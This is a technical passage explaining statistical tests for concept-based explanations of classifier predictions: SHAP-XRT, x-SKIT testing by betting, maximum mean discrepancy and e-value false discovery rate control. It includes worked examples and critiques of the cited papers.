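In Burns and colleagues' test, everything outside the patch stays as it was. A doctor may have a different question, such as whether a patient's age affects a risk score once we know the patient's blood pressure and weight, with height left open. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, allow for this. Take an input x, a feature j and any set C of other features. Let X̃_C be a random input that agrees with x on the features in C, with the remaining features drawn from their conditional distribution given those values. The null hypothesis is

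f(X̃_{C∪{j}}) =ᵈ f(X̃_C),

where f is the whole model and =ᵈ means "has the same distribution as". If the null is true, also fixing feature j at its observed value leaves the distribution of the output unchanged.

The test follows the same steps as the conditional randomization test. It computes a statistic, such as the average output, on inputs with C and j fixed, and compares it with K values of that statistic from inputs with only C fixed. If C contains every feature except j, fixing C and j fixes the whole input, so the output is the single number f(x). The procedure then becomes the one Burns and colleagues use with repeated redraws.

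### What a large Shapley value implies

SHAP-XRT was mainly a way to find out what Shapley values mean statistically. In the paper's example, a patient's age, blood pressure, weight and height have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20, and a doctor has to decide which of these to report as important.

Write γ_C for the average change in the output when we fix feature j in addition to C:

γ_C = E[f(X̃_{C∪{j}}) − f(X̃_C)].

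The Shapley value φ_j is a weighted average of γ_C over all sets C that leave out j. With n features, the weight of C is 1/n divided by the number of these sets that are the same size as C. The Shapley value is the average effect of revealing feature j if we reveal the features one at a time in random order.

Each γ_C puts a limit on the expected p-value of the test for the same set C. Suppose that the output lies between 0 and 1, that each statistic is the output for one random input, and that K is very large. The expected p-value is then the probability that fixing j fails to raise the output. Since the output can't rise by more than 1, γ_C is at most the probability that it rises at all. It follows that

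expected p-value ≤ 1 − γ_C.

If γ_C is negative, Teneggi and colleagues also prove that the expected p-value is at least γ_C². At α = 0.05, these bounds divide the contributions into three ranges:

| Average contribution γ_C | What it implies about the test |
|---|---|
| above 0.95 | expected p-value below 0.05 |
| from −0.22 to 0.95 | nothing |
| below −0.22 | expected p-value above 0.05 |

Reversing the argument for the upper bound gives a tighter lower bound of −γ_C on the expected p-value, so any contribution below −0.05 would be enough for the last row. The upper bound has no similar improvement, and a feature must move the output almost all the way from 0 to 1 before its contribution guarantees an expected p-value below 0.05.

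The Shapley value corresponds to a broader null, that feature j makes no difference for any set C. The expected p-value for this null is at most about 2(1 − φ_j). For the patient's weight, this bound is 2 × 0.65 = 1.3, which is uninformative because a p-value can't exceed 1. A Shapley value would have to be at least 0.975 to lower the bound to 0.05. None of the patient's four values is close to that, so they don't justify reporting any of the features as statistically important, but they don't show that the features are unimportant either.

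Rejecting the broader null would show only that the feature matters for at least one set C. We can conclude that it matters for every C only if φ_j is even closer to 1. The difference between φ_j and 1 must be smaller than the smallest weight in the average, which is 1/12 for 4 features but about 1 in 1.8 million for 20.

The bounds are loose partly because Shapley values compare averages, while the null compares whole distributions. Suppose the output is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, but is always 0.5 once we fix feature j. The average stays at 0.5, so γ_C = 0, even though the distribution has changed.

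A feature with a Shapley value near −1 greatly lowers the output, so Teneggi and colleagues can't be right when they write that it does not contribute to the distribution of the response. Their test misses the decrease because its p-value is one-sided and detects only increases. Running the test on 1 − f would detect the decrease, as they note elsewhere in the paper.

### Three null hypotheses for concepts

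Teneggi and Sulam replace input features with concept scores. They define three null hypotheses, where Ŷ is the model's output for one class and Z_j is the score of concept j, both taken as random variables over a population:

| | Null hypothesis | What the radiologist would be asking |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Ŷ ⊥ Z_j | Across all scans, is the malignancy score related to the spiculation score? |
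| Global conditional | Ŷ ⊥ Z_j given all other concept scores | Is it related to spiculation beyond what the other concepts on the list account for? |
| Local | g(H̃_{S∪{j}}) =ᵈ g(H̃_S) | For this scan, with the scores in S fixed, does also fixing the spiculation score change the distribution of the malignancy score? |

In the local null, g is the head and S is the conditioning set, a set of concepts that excludes j. H̃_S is the embedding of a random member of the population whose scores for the concepts in S equal the input's. If S contains only "size" and j is "spiculation", H̃_S is the embedding of a random scan with the same size score as this one, and H̃_{S∪{j}} is the embedding of a random scan with the same size and spiculation scores. The local null has the same form as in SHAP-XRT, but the draws are embeddings instead of images. The user has to estimate the distribution of these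 embeddings from data.

All three nulls are about the model's prediction, whereas other tests in this family are about the true outcome. For example, *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (2026) tests whether a feature provides information about the target beyond what the other features already provide. The two kinds of test can give different answers. If the classifier has learned a spurious link between spiculation and some scanner setting, the malignancy score may depend on a concept that has no bearing on whether this kind of nodule is cancerous.

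Concepts also mostly avoid the problem that Burns and colleagues found with pixels, because the output can usually still vary after we fix every concept score on a short list. The zebra head from the earlier examples is an exception, because it is an exact combination of the vectors for stripes and water. With S = {stripes, water}, the first photograph's output is 0.48 for every embedding we could draw, so no other concept can matter given those two. This includes grass, even though moving the embedding towards grass raises the class score.

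Grass does matter to the same photograph if S contains only stripes. Suppose embeddings have length 1 and are spread evenly in all directions. If we fix the stripes score at 0.8, the output can be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. If we also fix the grass score at 0.36, only two embeddings remain, with outputs of 0.48 and 0.94.

A concept can matter in this sense without changing the average output. Suppose the malignancy score equals the spiculation score plus something unrelated, and this nodule has exactly average spiculation. Fixing the spiculation score does not change the average output but narrows the spread of outputs, so the local null is false and spiculation matters. Under Burns and colleagues' definition, a feature with an average value would not be important in this case, because the observed output is in the middle of the range of redrawn outputs. A user who reads "spiculation mattered"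 as "spiculation raised the score" could therefore be wrong.

### Why the angle between the head and the concept does not settle it

The earlier examples with a linear head illustrated Teneggi and Sulam's Lemma 1: knowing whether a concept vector is perpendicular to the weights w does not tell us whether the global null is true. In the example where a concept made no difference despite not being perpendicular to the weights, the output was constant. The same thing can happen when the output varies. Take w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), let the vector for stripes be (1, 0, 0), and suppose the population consists of four equally common embeddings:

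| Embedding | Stripes score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.2, 0.77) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| (0.6, −0.7, 0.39) | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| (−0.6, 0.7, 0.39) | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| (−0.6, 0.2, 0.77) | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Whatever the stripes score is, the output is equally likely to be 0.2 or −0.2. Stripes push the output up through the first coordinate. But in this population, embeddings with more stripes have less of the second coordinate, which the head weights more heavily, and the two effects cancel. So the global null and the local null with an empty S are both true. TCAV would still give stripes its maximum score of 1, because the gradient along the concept vector is 0.6 everywhere.

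Unlike that gradient, the null hypotheses depend on which embeddings occur in the data, so the output of the same classifier head can depend on stripes in one collection of photographs but not in another.

### What the conditioning set changes

Even with a fixed classifier, image and population, the answer can still depend on S. Suppose photographs show stripes half the time and grass half the time, independently, and the class score is

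0.2 + 0.6 · stripes · grass,

where each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score is 0.8 for photographs with both and 0.2 for all others. These are the results of testing stripes on two photographs:

| Photograph | S | Chance of 0.8 with S fixed | Chance of 0.8 with stripes also fixed | Do stripes matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, no grass | empty | 1/4 | 1/2 | yes |
| Stripes, no grass | {grass} | 0 | 0 | no |
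| Stripes and grass | empty | 1/4 | 1/2 | yes |
| Stripes and grass | {grass} | 1/2 | 1 | yes |

For the photograph without grass, both answers are correct. If we know only that there are stripes, a high score becomes more likely. Once we know that there is no grass, the score is 0.2 with or without stripes. Stripes contribute 0.15 when S is empty and 0 when S = {grass}. Their Shapley value is the average, 0.075, which differs from the contribution in either case.

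Grass matters to the prediction for that photograph under either choice of S, even though the photograph has no grass. Fixing grass at 0 rules out a score of 0.8, which would otherwise have probability 1/4 with S empty or 1/2 with S = {stripes}. A concept can therefore matter because it is absent, so a report that "grass" was important does not mean the photograph contains grass.

Teneggi and Sulam built the same kind of interaction into one of their experiments. They generated images of coloured digits in which an extra red three appears with probability 90% if the number of orange threes times the number of green fives is at least 3, and with probability 10% otherwise. They then trained a network to count the digits. In an image with no orange threes, the product is 0 however many green fives there are. If S contains the number of orange threes, the green fives should not matter to the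 predicted number of red threes in that image, though they can matter in an image with one or two orange threes. (This is about dependence, since a network can count red threes without looking at the fives.)

The effect of one more concept often shrinks as S grows, as Teneggi and Sulam expect, because the concepts in S already account for part of the output. But a concept can also matter with a larger S when it does not matter with a smaller one. For example, suppose the rule changes so that the score is 0.8 if exactly one of stripes and grass is present and 0.2 otherwise. For the photograph with stripes and no grass, fixing stripes alone leaves the chance of 0.8 at 1/2, so stripes do not matter with S empty. With S = {grass}, fixing stripes raises the chance from 1/2 to 1, so stripes matter. Neither choice of S is stricter in general, and a user who tests only one of them can miss a real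 dependence.

If a radiologist's list includes two near-synonyms, such as "spiculation" and "spiky outline", and their scores are almost the same on every scan, neither will matter much once the other is in S. The malignancy score could therefore depend heavily on the shape of the edge without either concept passing the test. The same happens with units inside a network, many of which respond to nearly the same pattern. The method in *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* groups correlated units and tests each group as a whole before testing smaller groups within it. For a short list of concepts, removing the duplicates or keeping them out of S may be enough.

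Testing every possible S is not feasible. With 20 concepts, each concept has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible conditioning sets, and each set has its own null hypothesis. For photographs of birds, Teneggi and Sulam ran 100 tests per concept, each with a random S of a fixed size (1, 2 or 4), and reported how often the tests rejected the null hypothesis. This gives a useful overview, but a rejection rate of 50% could mean either that the concept matters for half of the sets and the test always detects it, or that it matters for all of them and the test detects it half the time.

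The radiologist wanted to know from the start whether spiculation mattered beyond size, so the natural choice is S = {size}. If the test rejects, the full claim is that, among scans with this nodule's size score, also fixing the spiculation score at this nodule's value changes the distribution of the malignancy score. "Spiculation mattered" leaves out the conditioning set S, and could be false for the same scan with a different S.

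## How does the test work, and why does it limit false positives?

x-SKIT tests the local null hypothesis by betting against it. In each round, an imaginary bettor stakes money on being able to tell apart two kinds of output that have the same distribution if the null is true. Nobody can expect to profit from such bets under the null, so a large profit is evidence against it.

### Wealth as a measure of evidence

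Testing by betting goes back to Jean Ville's 1939 thesis, and Glenn Shafer popularised it under that name in 2021. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2021) summarises Shafer's principle. Someone who claims that a random quantity has a certain distribution should be willing to sell any bet on it for its expected value under that distribution. If a sceptic keeps buying such bets and ends up rich, we have reason to doubt the claim.

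The bettor starts with wealth K_0 = 1, and after round t has

K_t = K_{t−1}(1 + v_t κ_t).

The payoff κ_t, between −1 and 1, is the profit or loss per unit staked. The betting fraction v_t is the share of wealth that the bettor stakes, and they must choose it before they see the round's outcome. x-SKIT keeps this fraction between 0 and 1. The test rejects the null as soon as wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

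Suppose v is always 0.5 and the payoff is 0.4 in winning rounds and 0 in the others. Each win multiplies wealth by 1.2, so wealth is 18.5 after 16 wins and 22.2 after 17, when the test rejects. With a payoff of 0.1, each win multiplies wealth by only 1.05, and the test needs 62 wins. Real games also have losses, and a win of 0.4 followed by a loss of 0.4 leaves the bettor with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of their starting wealth. A bettor who wins only half the time therefore slowly loses money.

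### Why wealth rarely reaches 20 if the null is true

The bound on false positives requires a fair game. Whatever happened in earlier rounds, the expected payoff of the next round must be 0 if the null is true. Ramdas (2026), in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting*, gives a short proof that this is enough. For α = 0.05 it goes as follows:

1. The bettor chooses v_t before the round, so their expected wealth after it is K_{t−1}(1 + v_t · 0) = K_{t−1}. They also can't lose more than they stake, so wealth never falls below 0. A process that is never negative, and whose expected next value is never above its current value, is called a nonnegative supermartingale.
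2. Suppose the bettor stops when wealth reaches 20, or after N rounds if it hasn't. A stopping rule can't make a fair game profitable, so their expected final wealth is still at most 1.
3. Let p be the probability of reaching 20 within N rounds. Final wealth is at least 20 with probability p and at least 0 otherwise, so its expected value is at least 20p. It follows that 20p ≤ 1, or p ≤ 0.05.
4. This is true for every N, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is also at most 0.05.

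The general result is Ville's inequality: under the null, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

The user can therefore check the wealth after every round and stop at any time. Someone who runs an ordinary test at α = 0.05 on up to ten separate batches of data, stopping at the first rejection, has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of a false positive. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. Podkopaev, Blöbaum and colleagues point out in *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* (2022) that this generally leaves the test with low power. A betting test needs no such correction, because Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false positive across all rounds combined.

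Ville's inequality covers only one game, though. A user can safely continue a losing game, but restarting with a wealth of 1 gives another chance of up to 5% of a false positive. After ten games, the total chance could again be 40%.

The bettor's wealth when they stop is an e-value, which *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) defines as a nonnegative random variable whose expected value is at most 1 under the null. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, so a user who stops with a wealth of 8 can report p = 1/8 = 0.125. By Ville's inequality, the reciprocal of the highest wealth reached during a game is also a valid p-value. The highest wealth itself is not an e-value, because no bettor knows at the time that they have reached the peak.

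### One round of x-SKIT

Take the radiologist's scan, with size in the conditioning set S and spiculation as the tested concept j. Each round of Teneggi and Sulam's algorithm has these steps:

1. Draw a random embedding that has this nodule's size and spiculation scores. Separately, draw a random embedding that has this nodule's size score, with spiculation left open.
2. Run the head on both embeddings to get two malignancy scores, Ŷ_{S∪{j}} and Ŷ_S.
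3. Compute the payoff κ_t = tanh(ρ_t(Ŷ_{S∪{j}}) − ρ_t(Ŷ_S)).
4. Update the wealth, and reject the null if it has reached 1/α.
5. Otherwise, choose the next betting fraction and go on to the next round.

The function ρ_t is the bettor's current estimate of how the two kinds of output differ. It is high for outputs that resemble earlier ones with spiculation fixed, and low for outputs that resemble earlier ones with spiculation open. Because tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1 and keeps its sign, the bettor wins if ρ_t is higher for the output that had spiculation fixed.

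To measure resemblance, x-SKIT uses a kernel, a function k(a, b) that gives the similarity of two outputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2ℓ²),

which is 1 for equal outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth ℓ controls how fast it falls. The value of ρ_t(y) is the average similarity of y to the earlier outputs with spiculation fixed, minus its average similarity to the earlier outputs with spiculation open.

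Suppose ℓ = 0.2 and the first three rounds give these malignancy scores:

| Round | Spiculation fixed | Spiculation open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

By round 3, the bettor has learned ρ from rounds 1 and 2. For the output 0.8, the average similarities are 0.94 and 0.23, so ρ(0.8) = 0.71. For the output 0.3, they are 0.09 and 0.74, so ρ(0.3) = −0.65. The difference is 1.37, and the payoff is tanh(1.37) = 0.88. The bettor staked nothing in the first two rounds, so their wealth is still 1. With a betting fraction of 0.5, it rises to 1.44.

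None of these steps uses the scan's own malignancy score. x-SKIT takes only the scan's concept scores as input. If two scans have the same size and spiculation scores, the local null hypothesis and the test are the same for both, even if the classifier scores one nodule as malignant and the other as harmless.

### Why the payoff is fair

If the null is true, the two outputs in a round are independent draws from the same distribution. The pair (0.8, 0.3) is then as likely as (0.3, 0.8). Swapping the outputs in round 3 changes the payoff from 0.88 to −0.88, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Every possible win has an equally likely loss of the same size, so the expected payoff is 0 and the game is fair.

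This argument assumes nothing about the classifier, the shape of the output's distribution, or the quality of ρ. If ρ is useless, the bettor's wealth won't grow much when the null is false, so the test loses power, but the bound on false positives still holds.

The bettor must not use the current round's outputs to choose ρ, however. Suppose they did, and set ρ(y) = k(a, y) − k(b, y), where a and b are the two outputs they are about to bet on. Then

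ρ(a) − ρ(b) = 2 − 2k(a, b),

which is never negative. The bettor would win almost every round even if the null were true. The betting fraction must also depend only on earlier rounds, for the same reason. Finally, the proof requires exact draws from the two distributions of embeddings, which in practice a user has to estimate.

SKIT and c-SKIT, the two tests for whole populations, use the same game with different pairs. Podkopaev and colleagues developed SKIT to test whether any two quantities are independent. It takes two scans at a time and swaps their concept scores. If one scan has a malignancy score of 0.9 and a spiculation score of 0.8, and the other has 0.1 and 0.2, the swapped pairs are (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8). Under independence, the swapped pairs are as likely as the real ones, so the bettor can't expect to profit from trying to tell them apart. Podkopaev and colleagues show that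 SKIT stays valid when the data drift, as long as the distributions of the two quantities don't change at the same time.

c-SKIT tests whether the output depends on a concept beyond what the other concepts account for. It replaces each scan's score for the tested concept with a random draw given the scan's other scores, as the conditional randomization test does. The bettor then tries to tell real scans from altered ones. Teneggi and Sulam prove that c-SKIT and x-SKIT are fair by the same symmetry argument.

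### Maximum mean discrepancy

The choice of ρ comes from a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For distributions P and Q, it is

MMD(P, Q) = max over ρ of (E_P[ρ(Y)] − E_Q[ρ(Y)]).

We take the maximum only over functions that are built from the kernel and have a norm of at most 1, where the norm measures a function's size and roughness. Without this limit, we could make the difference as large as we like by multiplying ρ by a big number.

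The function that achieves the maximum is called the witness function, and it is proportional to μ_P − μ_Q. Here μ_P(y) = E_P[k(Y, y)] is the mean embedding of P, which gives the average similarity of y to a draw from P. (It is unrelated to the embedding of an image.) x-SKIT's ρ_t estimates μ_P − μ_Q from the earlier rounds, so the bettor gets better at telling the two kinds of output apart over time. Teneggi and Sulam describe ρ_t as an estimate of the MMD, but strictly it estimates the witness function, without the scaling that would give it a norm of 1.

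The MMD can detect every difference between distributions only if the kernel is characteristic, which means that different distributions always have different mean embeddings. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but the linear kernel, k(a, b) = ab, is not, because its mean embedding depends only on the average of the distribution.

In the earlier example, fixing a feature changes the output from an even split between 0.2 and 0.8 to a constant 0.5. The average stays the same, so the MMD with a linear kernel is 0, and the bettor has nothing to learn, however many rounds they play. With a Gaussian kernel and ℓ = 0.2, the MMD is 0.93. Once the bettor has learned ρ, the payoff is 0.69 in every round, and with a betting fraction of 0.5 their wealth grows from 1 to 20 in 11 rounds. In one of Teneggi and Sulam's simulations, c-SKIT with a linear kernel likewise failed to reject the null hypothesis,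 however strong the dependence was.

A bettor who knew both distributions could need far fewer than 11 rounds. Ramdas proves that the logarithm of wealth can't grow faster in the long run than 2 JS(P, Q) per round, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. This limit is largest, at log 4, when the distributions don't overlap, as in the last example. Wealth could then quadruple every round and pass 20 in three rounds. Ramdas also constructs tests that approach the limit without knowing the distributions in advance. But their advantage is guaranteed only in the long run, and in some of Ramdas's experiments the kernel test of Shekhar and Ramdas stopped sooner.

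### How much to stake

A bettor with a real advantage can still go broke by staking too much. Podkopaev and colleagues give the example of a bet that pays 1 with probability 3/5 and −1 with probability 2/5. The best fraction to stake is 1/5, which makes the logarithm of wealth grow by about 0.02 per round on average. At twice that fraction the average growth is slightly negative:

0.6 · log 1.4 + 0.4 · log 0.6 ≈ −0.002.

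Wealth then tends to 0, although every bet is in the bettor's favour. The best fraction depends on the unknown distributions, so the bettor has to learn it during the game.

x-SKIT does this with a rule called the online Newton step. It starts with v_1 = 0 and a_0 = 1, and after each round it computes

z_t = κ_t / (1 + v_t κ_t),
a_t = a_{t−1} + z_t²,
v_{t+1} = v_t + (2 / (2 − log 3)) · z_t / a_t.

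If the new fraction falls outside the allowed range, the rule moves it to the nearest end. z_t is the rate at which the logarithm of wealth would have risen with a slightly larger stake. The rule therefore raises the stake after a win and lowers it after a loss, by amounts that tend to shrink as a_t grows. In the lung nodule example, the payoff in round 2 is 0.81, and the formula gives v_3 = 1.08. Podkopaev and colleagues limit the fraction to 1/2, which would give the 0.5 used in that example. Teneggi and Sulam allow fractions up to 1.

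All three papers seem to have misprinted the rule, which matters to anyone implementing it. Teneggi and Sulam's version has a_t where v_t should be in the last line. Since a_t starts at 1 and never falls, their bettor would stake everything in nearly every round. Shekhar and Ramdas, and Podkopaev and colleagues, place v_t correctly but use minus signs where the formulas above have plus signs. Those signs would suit a game in which wealth is multiplied by 1 − v_t κ_t. In the game these papers define, they would make the bettor lower the stake after a win. Under the limits of Podkopaev and colleagues, which don't allow negative stakes, a bettor who won every round would never stake anything. The experiments presumably used a correct version, since the tests did reject false nulls. The errors could affect only the power of the tests, because every version chooses the stake from earlier rounds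 alone.

Teneggi and Sulam also quote a guarantee on how fast wealth grows under this rule. In terms of the payoffs, it is

log K_t ≥ (κ_1 + … + κ_t)² / 8t − log t.

Teneggi and Sulam take the guarantee from Shekhar and Ramdas but print v instead of κ, which would make it a statement about the betting fractions. They probably do so because Shekhar and Ramdas use v for the payoffs. Shekhar and Ramdas also allow negative betting fractions, down to −1/2, which let the bettor profit from a run of negative payoffs. Teneggi and Sulam's bettor can't do this, so the guarantee can't hold for every sequence of payoffs in their version.

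Even where the guarantee holds, it is too weak to be much use in practice. If the average payoff is 0.4, wealth is guaranteed to reach 20 only after 456 rounds, and if the average is 0.1, only after about 9,700. Teneggi and Sulam ran x-SKIT on photographs for at most 200 rounds per test. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often the test detects a concept that matters.

### Comparison with tests based on p-values

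An ordinary randomization test of the same null hypothesis would fix the number of draws in advance. Shekhar and Ramdas note that permutation tests based on the MMD usually recompute the statistic 200 to 1,000 times to find the rejection threshold. A betting test has a known threshold, 1/α, and can stop early if the difference is obvious. This matters when each draw takes a lot of computation. The user also doesn't have to guess how many draws will be enough. x-SKIT's computing time grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, because each round compares the new outputs with all earlier ones, but these comparisons take little time for a few hundred rounds.

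The test has lower power against small differences. In the long run, the average of ρ(Ŷ_{S∪{j}}) − ρ(Ŷ_S) is the square of the MMD, so an MMD of 0.1 gives an average payoff of about 0.01. Even a bettor who staked everything in every round would typically need 300 rounds or more to reach a wealth of 20. With a Gaussian kernel of typical bandwidth, two bell curves have an MMD of 0.1 when their centres are a little under a quarter of a standard deviation apart. An ordinary t-test with 200 outputs of each kind would detect that difference about 60% of the time.

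The comparison favors the t-test because it tests only for differences in the average and would miss a change in spread. But the problem extends beyond x-SKIT. Ramdas reports that, even with the new procedure, rejecting at 1/α has vanishing power against differences that shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. Ordinary tests can still detect differences of that size. One drawback of being allowed to stop at any time is that weak effects take longer to find.

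### Ranking concepts by rejection time

Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by rejection time, the number of rounds until a test rejects, with the fastest rejection first. The idea is that a larger difference between the two distributions gives larger payoffs, so wealth grows faster and the test rejects sooner. They argue that p-values can't provide such a ranking because p-values don't measure effect sizes.

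There is some theory to support this. For their own MMD test, Shekhar and Ramdas prove that the expected rejection time is at most of the order of

σ² log(1/αΔ) / Δ² + log(1/Δ) / Δ,

where Δ is the MMD and σ² measures how much the outputs vary. If the first term dominates, halving the distance between the distributions roughly quadruples the bound. But this is only an upper limit, with an unspecified constant, so it can't tell us which of two concepts will be rejected first. Their test also learns ρ in a different way and doesn't use tanh. Teneggi and Sulam say that guarantees on the rejection times of their own tests remain an open question. A user therefore has a bound on the probability that an irrelevant concept passes the test, but no bound on the probability that two concepts are in the wrong order.

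Rejection times also vary from run to run because the draws are random, so Teneggi and Sulam average them over 100 repetitions. Concepts that don't reach the threshold before the last round all get the maximum time, so a single run can't rank them against each other.

Even a perfectly stable ranking would measure how easy it is to tell the outputs with a concept fixed from those without it, not how far the concept moves the output. In their experiments on photographs, Teneggi and Sulam set the bandwidth of x-SKIT's kernel to the median distance between outputs. If all the outputs are squeezed closer together, the bandwidth shrinks by the same factor, and the payoffs stay the same. Suppose fixing spiculation moves the malignancy score from between 0.2 and 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.9, while fixing brightness moves it from between 0.502 and 0.504 to between 0.507 and 0.509. If the scores have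 the same pattern within these ranges, the two concepts will have the same average rejection time, although spiculation's effect is a hundred times as large. A radiologist who wants to know how much spiculation changed the score would also need to compare the two sets of outputs.

### What α means

For a fixed classifier, scan, concept and conditioning set, the null hypothesis is either true or false, and only the draws of embeddings vary between runs of the test. If the null is true and a user repeats the test with new draws each time, the test will reject it in at most a share α of runs in the long run. If the null is false, every rejection is correct.

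The chance that a reported finding is wrong depends on how often the concept makes a difference, so it can be far from 5% even when α = 0.05. Suppose a hospital runs the test once on each of 1,000 scans, always asking about spiculation with size fixed. If spiculation makes no difference for any of them, the hospital can expect up to 50 findings, all wrong. If it makes a difference for every scan, there may be hundreds of findings, and all of them will be correct. Because α is the same in both cases, a radiologist who sees a single finding can't tell from α which case is closer to the truth.

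## What happens when many concepts are tested at once?

A radiologist will rarely ask about only one concept. Suppose they test 14 on the same scan, each at α = 0.05. Even if none of the concepts affects the prediction, the radiologist can expect up to 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 false positives. If each test uses its own random draws, the chance of at least one false positive is up to 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%. Teneggi and Sulam test 14 concepts per photograph to explain single predictions, and they add a correction to limit the false discovery rate.

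### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps the FWER at or below α by dividing α by the number of tests. For a betting test with 14 concepts and α = 0.05, this raises the wealth needed from 20 to 14/0.05 = 280. An irrelevant concept has at most a 1/280 chance of reaching 280, so the chance that any irrelevant concept does is at most 14/280 = 5%. This bound holds even if the tests share data, but concepts that matter also need far more evidence to pass.

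The false discovery rate (FDR) is more lenient. Suppose a procedure reports R concepts, and F of them make no difference. The false discovery proportion is F/R, or 0 if the procedure reports nothing, and the FDR is its expected value:

FDR = E[F/R].

If no concept matters, every finding is false, so the proportion of false findings is 0 when the procedure finds nothing and 1 otherwise, and the FDR equals the FWER. The two differ when some concepts matter. If a procedure finds nine concepts that matter and one that doesn't, the result counts toward the FWER as much as if all ten findings were false, but the proportion of false findings is only 0.1.

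The FDR is the average share of false findings over repeated runs, so a particular list can contain a much larger share. It also applies to one list at a time. A hospital that tests 14 concepts on each of 1,000 scans would have to treat all 14,000 tests as one list to control the FDR across all the scans.

### The e-BH procedure

The standard way to control the FDR is the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure, which uses p-values. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapt it to e-values, such as a bettor's wealth when they stop. Their procedure, e-BH, has three steps:

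1. Sort the m concepts by wealth, highest first.
2. Compare the k-th wealth on the list with the threshold m/(αk).
3. Find the largest k for which the wealth reaches the threshold, and report the top k concepts.

With 14 concepts and α = 0.05, the thresholds are 280, 140, 93.3, 70, 56, 46.7 and so on down to 20. Take these invented results:

| Rank | Wealth | Threshold | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
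| 1 | 400 | 280 | yes |
| 2 | 150 | 140 | yes |
| 3 | 90 | 93.3 | no |
| 4 | 75 | 70 | yes |
| 5 | 60 | 56 | yes |
| 6 | 25 | 46.7 | no |
| 7 to 14 | below 20 | 40 to 20 | no |

e-BH reports the top five. It includes the third concept, which missed its own threshold, because the fifth reached one. Bonferroni would report only the first concept, and a user who made no correction would report six.

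The e-BH procedure keeps the expected false discovery proportion at or below α. If it reports R concepts, each has a wealth E of at least m/(αR), so 1/R ≤ αE/m. Each false finding adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, which is therefore at most αE/m. The expected wealth of an irrelevant concept is at most 1, so each one adds at most α/m on average, and all of them together add at most α.

The proof only adds up expected values, so it holds however the tests depend on each other. BH has no such guarantee, and in the worst case its FDR is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), which is 16% for 14 tests at α = 0.05.

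Wang and Ramdas call a procedure self-consistent if every concept it reports has an e-value of at least m/(αR). The same proof covers all such procedures, and e-BH reports every concept that any of them would report. The proof also shows that if an irrelevant concept's e-value averages 1.2 instead of 1, the FDR is at most 1.2α.

In e-BH, m has to count every concept the user tested. Someone who looks at 14 results and keeps the seven most interesting must run e-BH on those seven at α/2, which gives the same thresholds as running it on all 14 at α.

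Padding a list with obvious concepts also makes it easier for a doubtful one to pass. If 13 concepts have enormous wealth, the fourteenth needs a wealth of only 20, the same as with no correction for multiple testing. The FDR stays low because one false finding among 14 is a small share, but that doesn't help a radiologist who cares mainly about the fourteenth.

Finally, the tests have to continue after wealth reaches 20. x-SKIT normally stops there, and because wealth can at most double in one round, it would stop with less than 40. e-BH could then report concepts only if at least eight of the 14 had reached 20.

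### The greedy version

Teneggi and Sulam use a variant of e-BH that also ranks the concepts. It uses the full history of each concept's wealth and first reports the concept whose wealth reached 280 earliest. It then reports the remaining concept whose wealth reached 140 earliest, and repeats this with a threshold of 93.3, and so on. It stops when no remaining concept's wealth ever reached the current threshold.

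Given the same wealths, this greedy rule is stricter than e-BH. In the example above, it reports two concepts instead of five, because none of the others reached 93.3. With two concepts on the list, the thresholds are 40 and 20. If both concepts have a wealth of 20, e-BH reports both and the greedy rule reports neither. If 14 concepts all have a wealth of 250, e-BH reports all 14 and the greedy rule reports none.

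The greedy rule is more lenient in another way, because it still counts wealth that a concept has since lost. Suppose concept B's wealth reaches 140 in round 60 and then falls to 3, and concept A's wealth reaches 280 in round 150. The greedy rule reports both concepts and gives B a rejection time of 60. Applying e-BH in round 150 would report only A.

### Does the greedy rule control the FDR?

Teneggi and Sulam justify their rule with Wang and Ramdas's result for self-consistent procedures, but that result requires e-values and doesn't apply here. Wealth is an e-value at any time the bettor might stop, as they note, but their rule picks each concept's stopping time in hindsight. In round 60, nobody could have known that 140 would be enough for B, since this depended on what happened to A 90 rounds later. The rule reports the same concepts as if we sorted them by the highest wealth each ever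 reached and went down the list until one missed its threshold. A bettor's highest wealth is not an e-value.

The FDR can in fact exceed α. Teneggi and Sulam don't consider this, but we can construct an example with 14 concepts and α = 0.05. One concept matters and always becomes enormously wealthy. The other 13 make no difference, and their tests depend on each other as follows:

- In 4.64% of runs, one of the 13 peaks above 280 and the others just clear the thresholds from 93.3 down to 20. The greedy rule reports all 14 concepts, and 13 of them are false findings.
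- In another 4.64% of runs, one of the 13 peaks between 140 and 280 and the rest stay below 20. The rule reports two concepts, one of them falsely.
- In all other runs, the 13 stay below 20.

If the peaks are randomly assigned to the concepts, each irrelevant concept reaches 20 in 5% of runs and 140 in 1 in 140 runs, so every test is valid on its own. But the false discovery rate is 4.64% × 13/14 + 4.64% × 1/2 = 6.6%.

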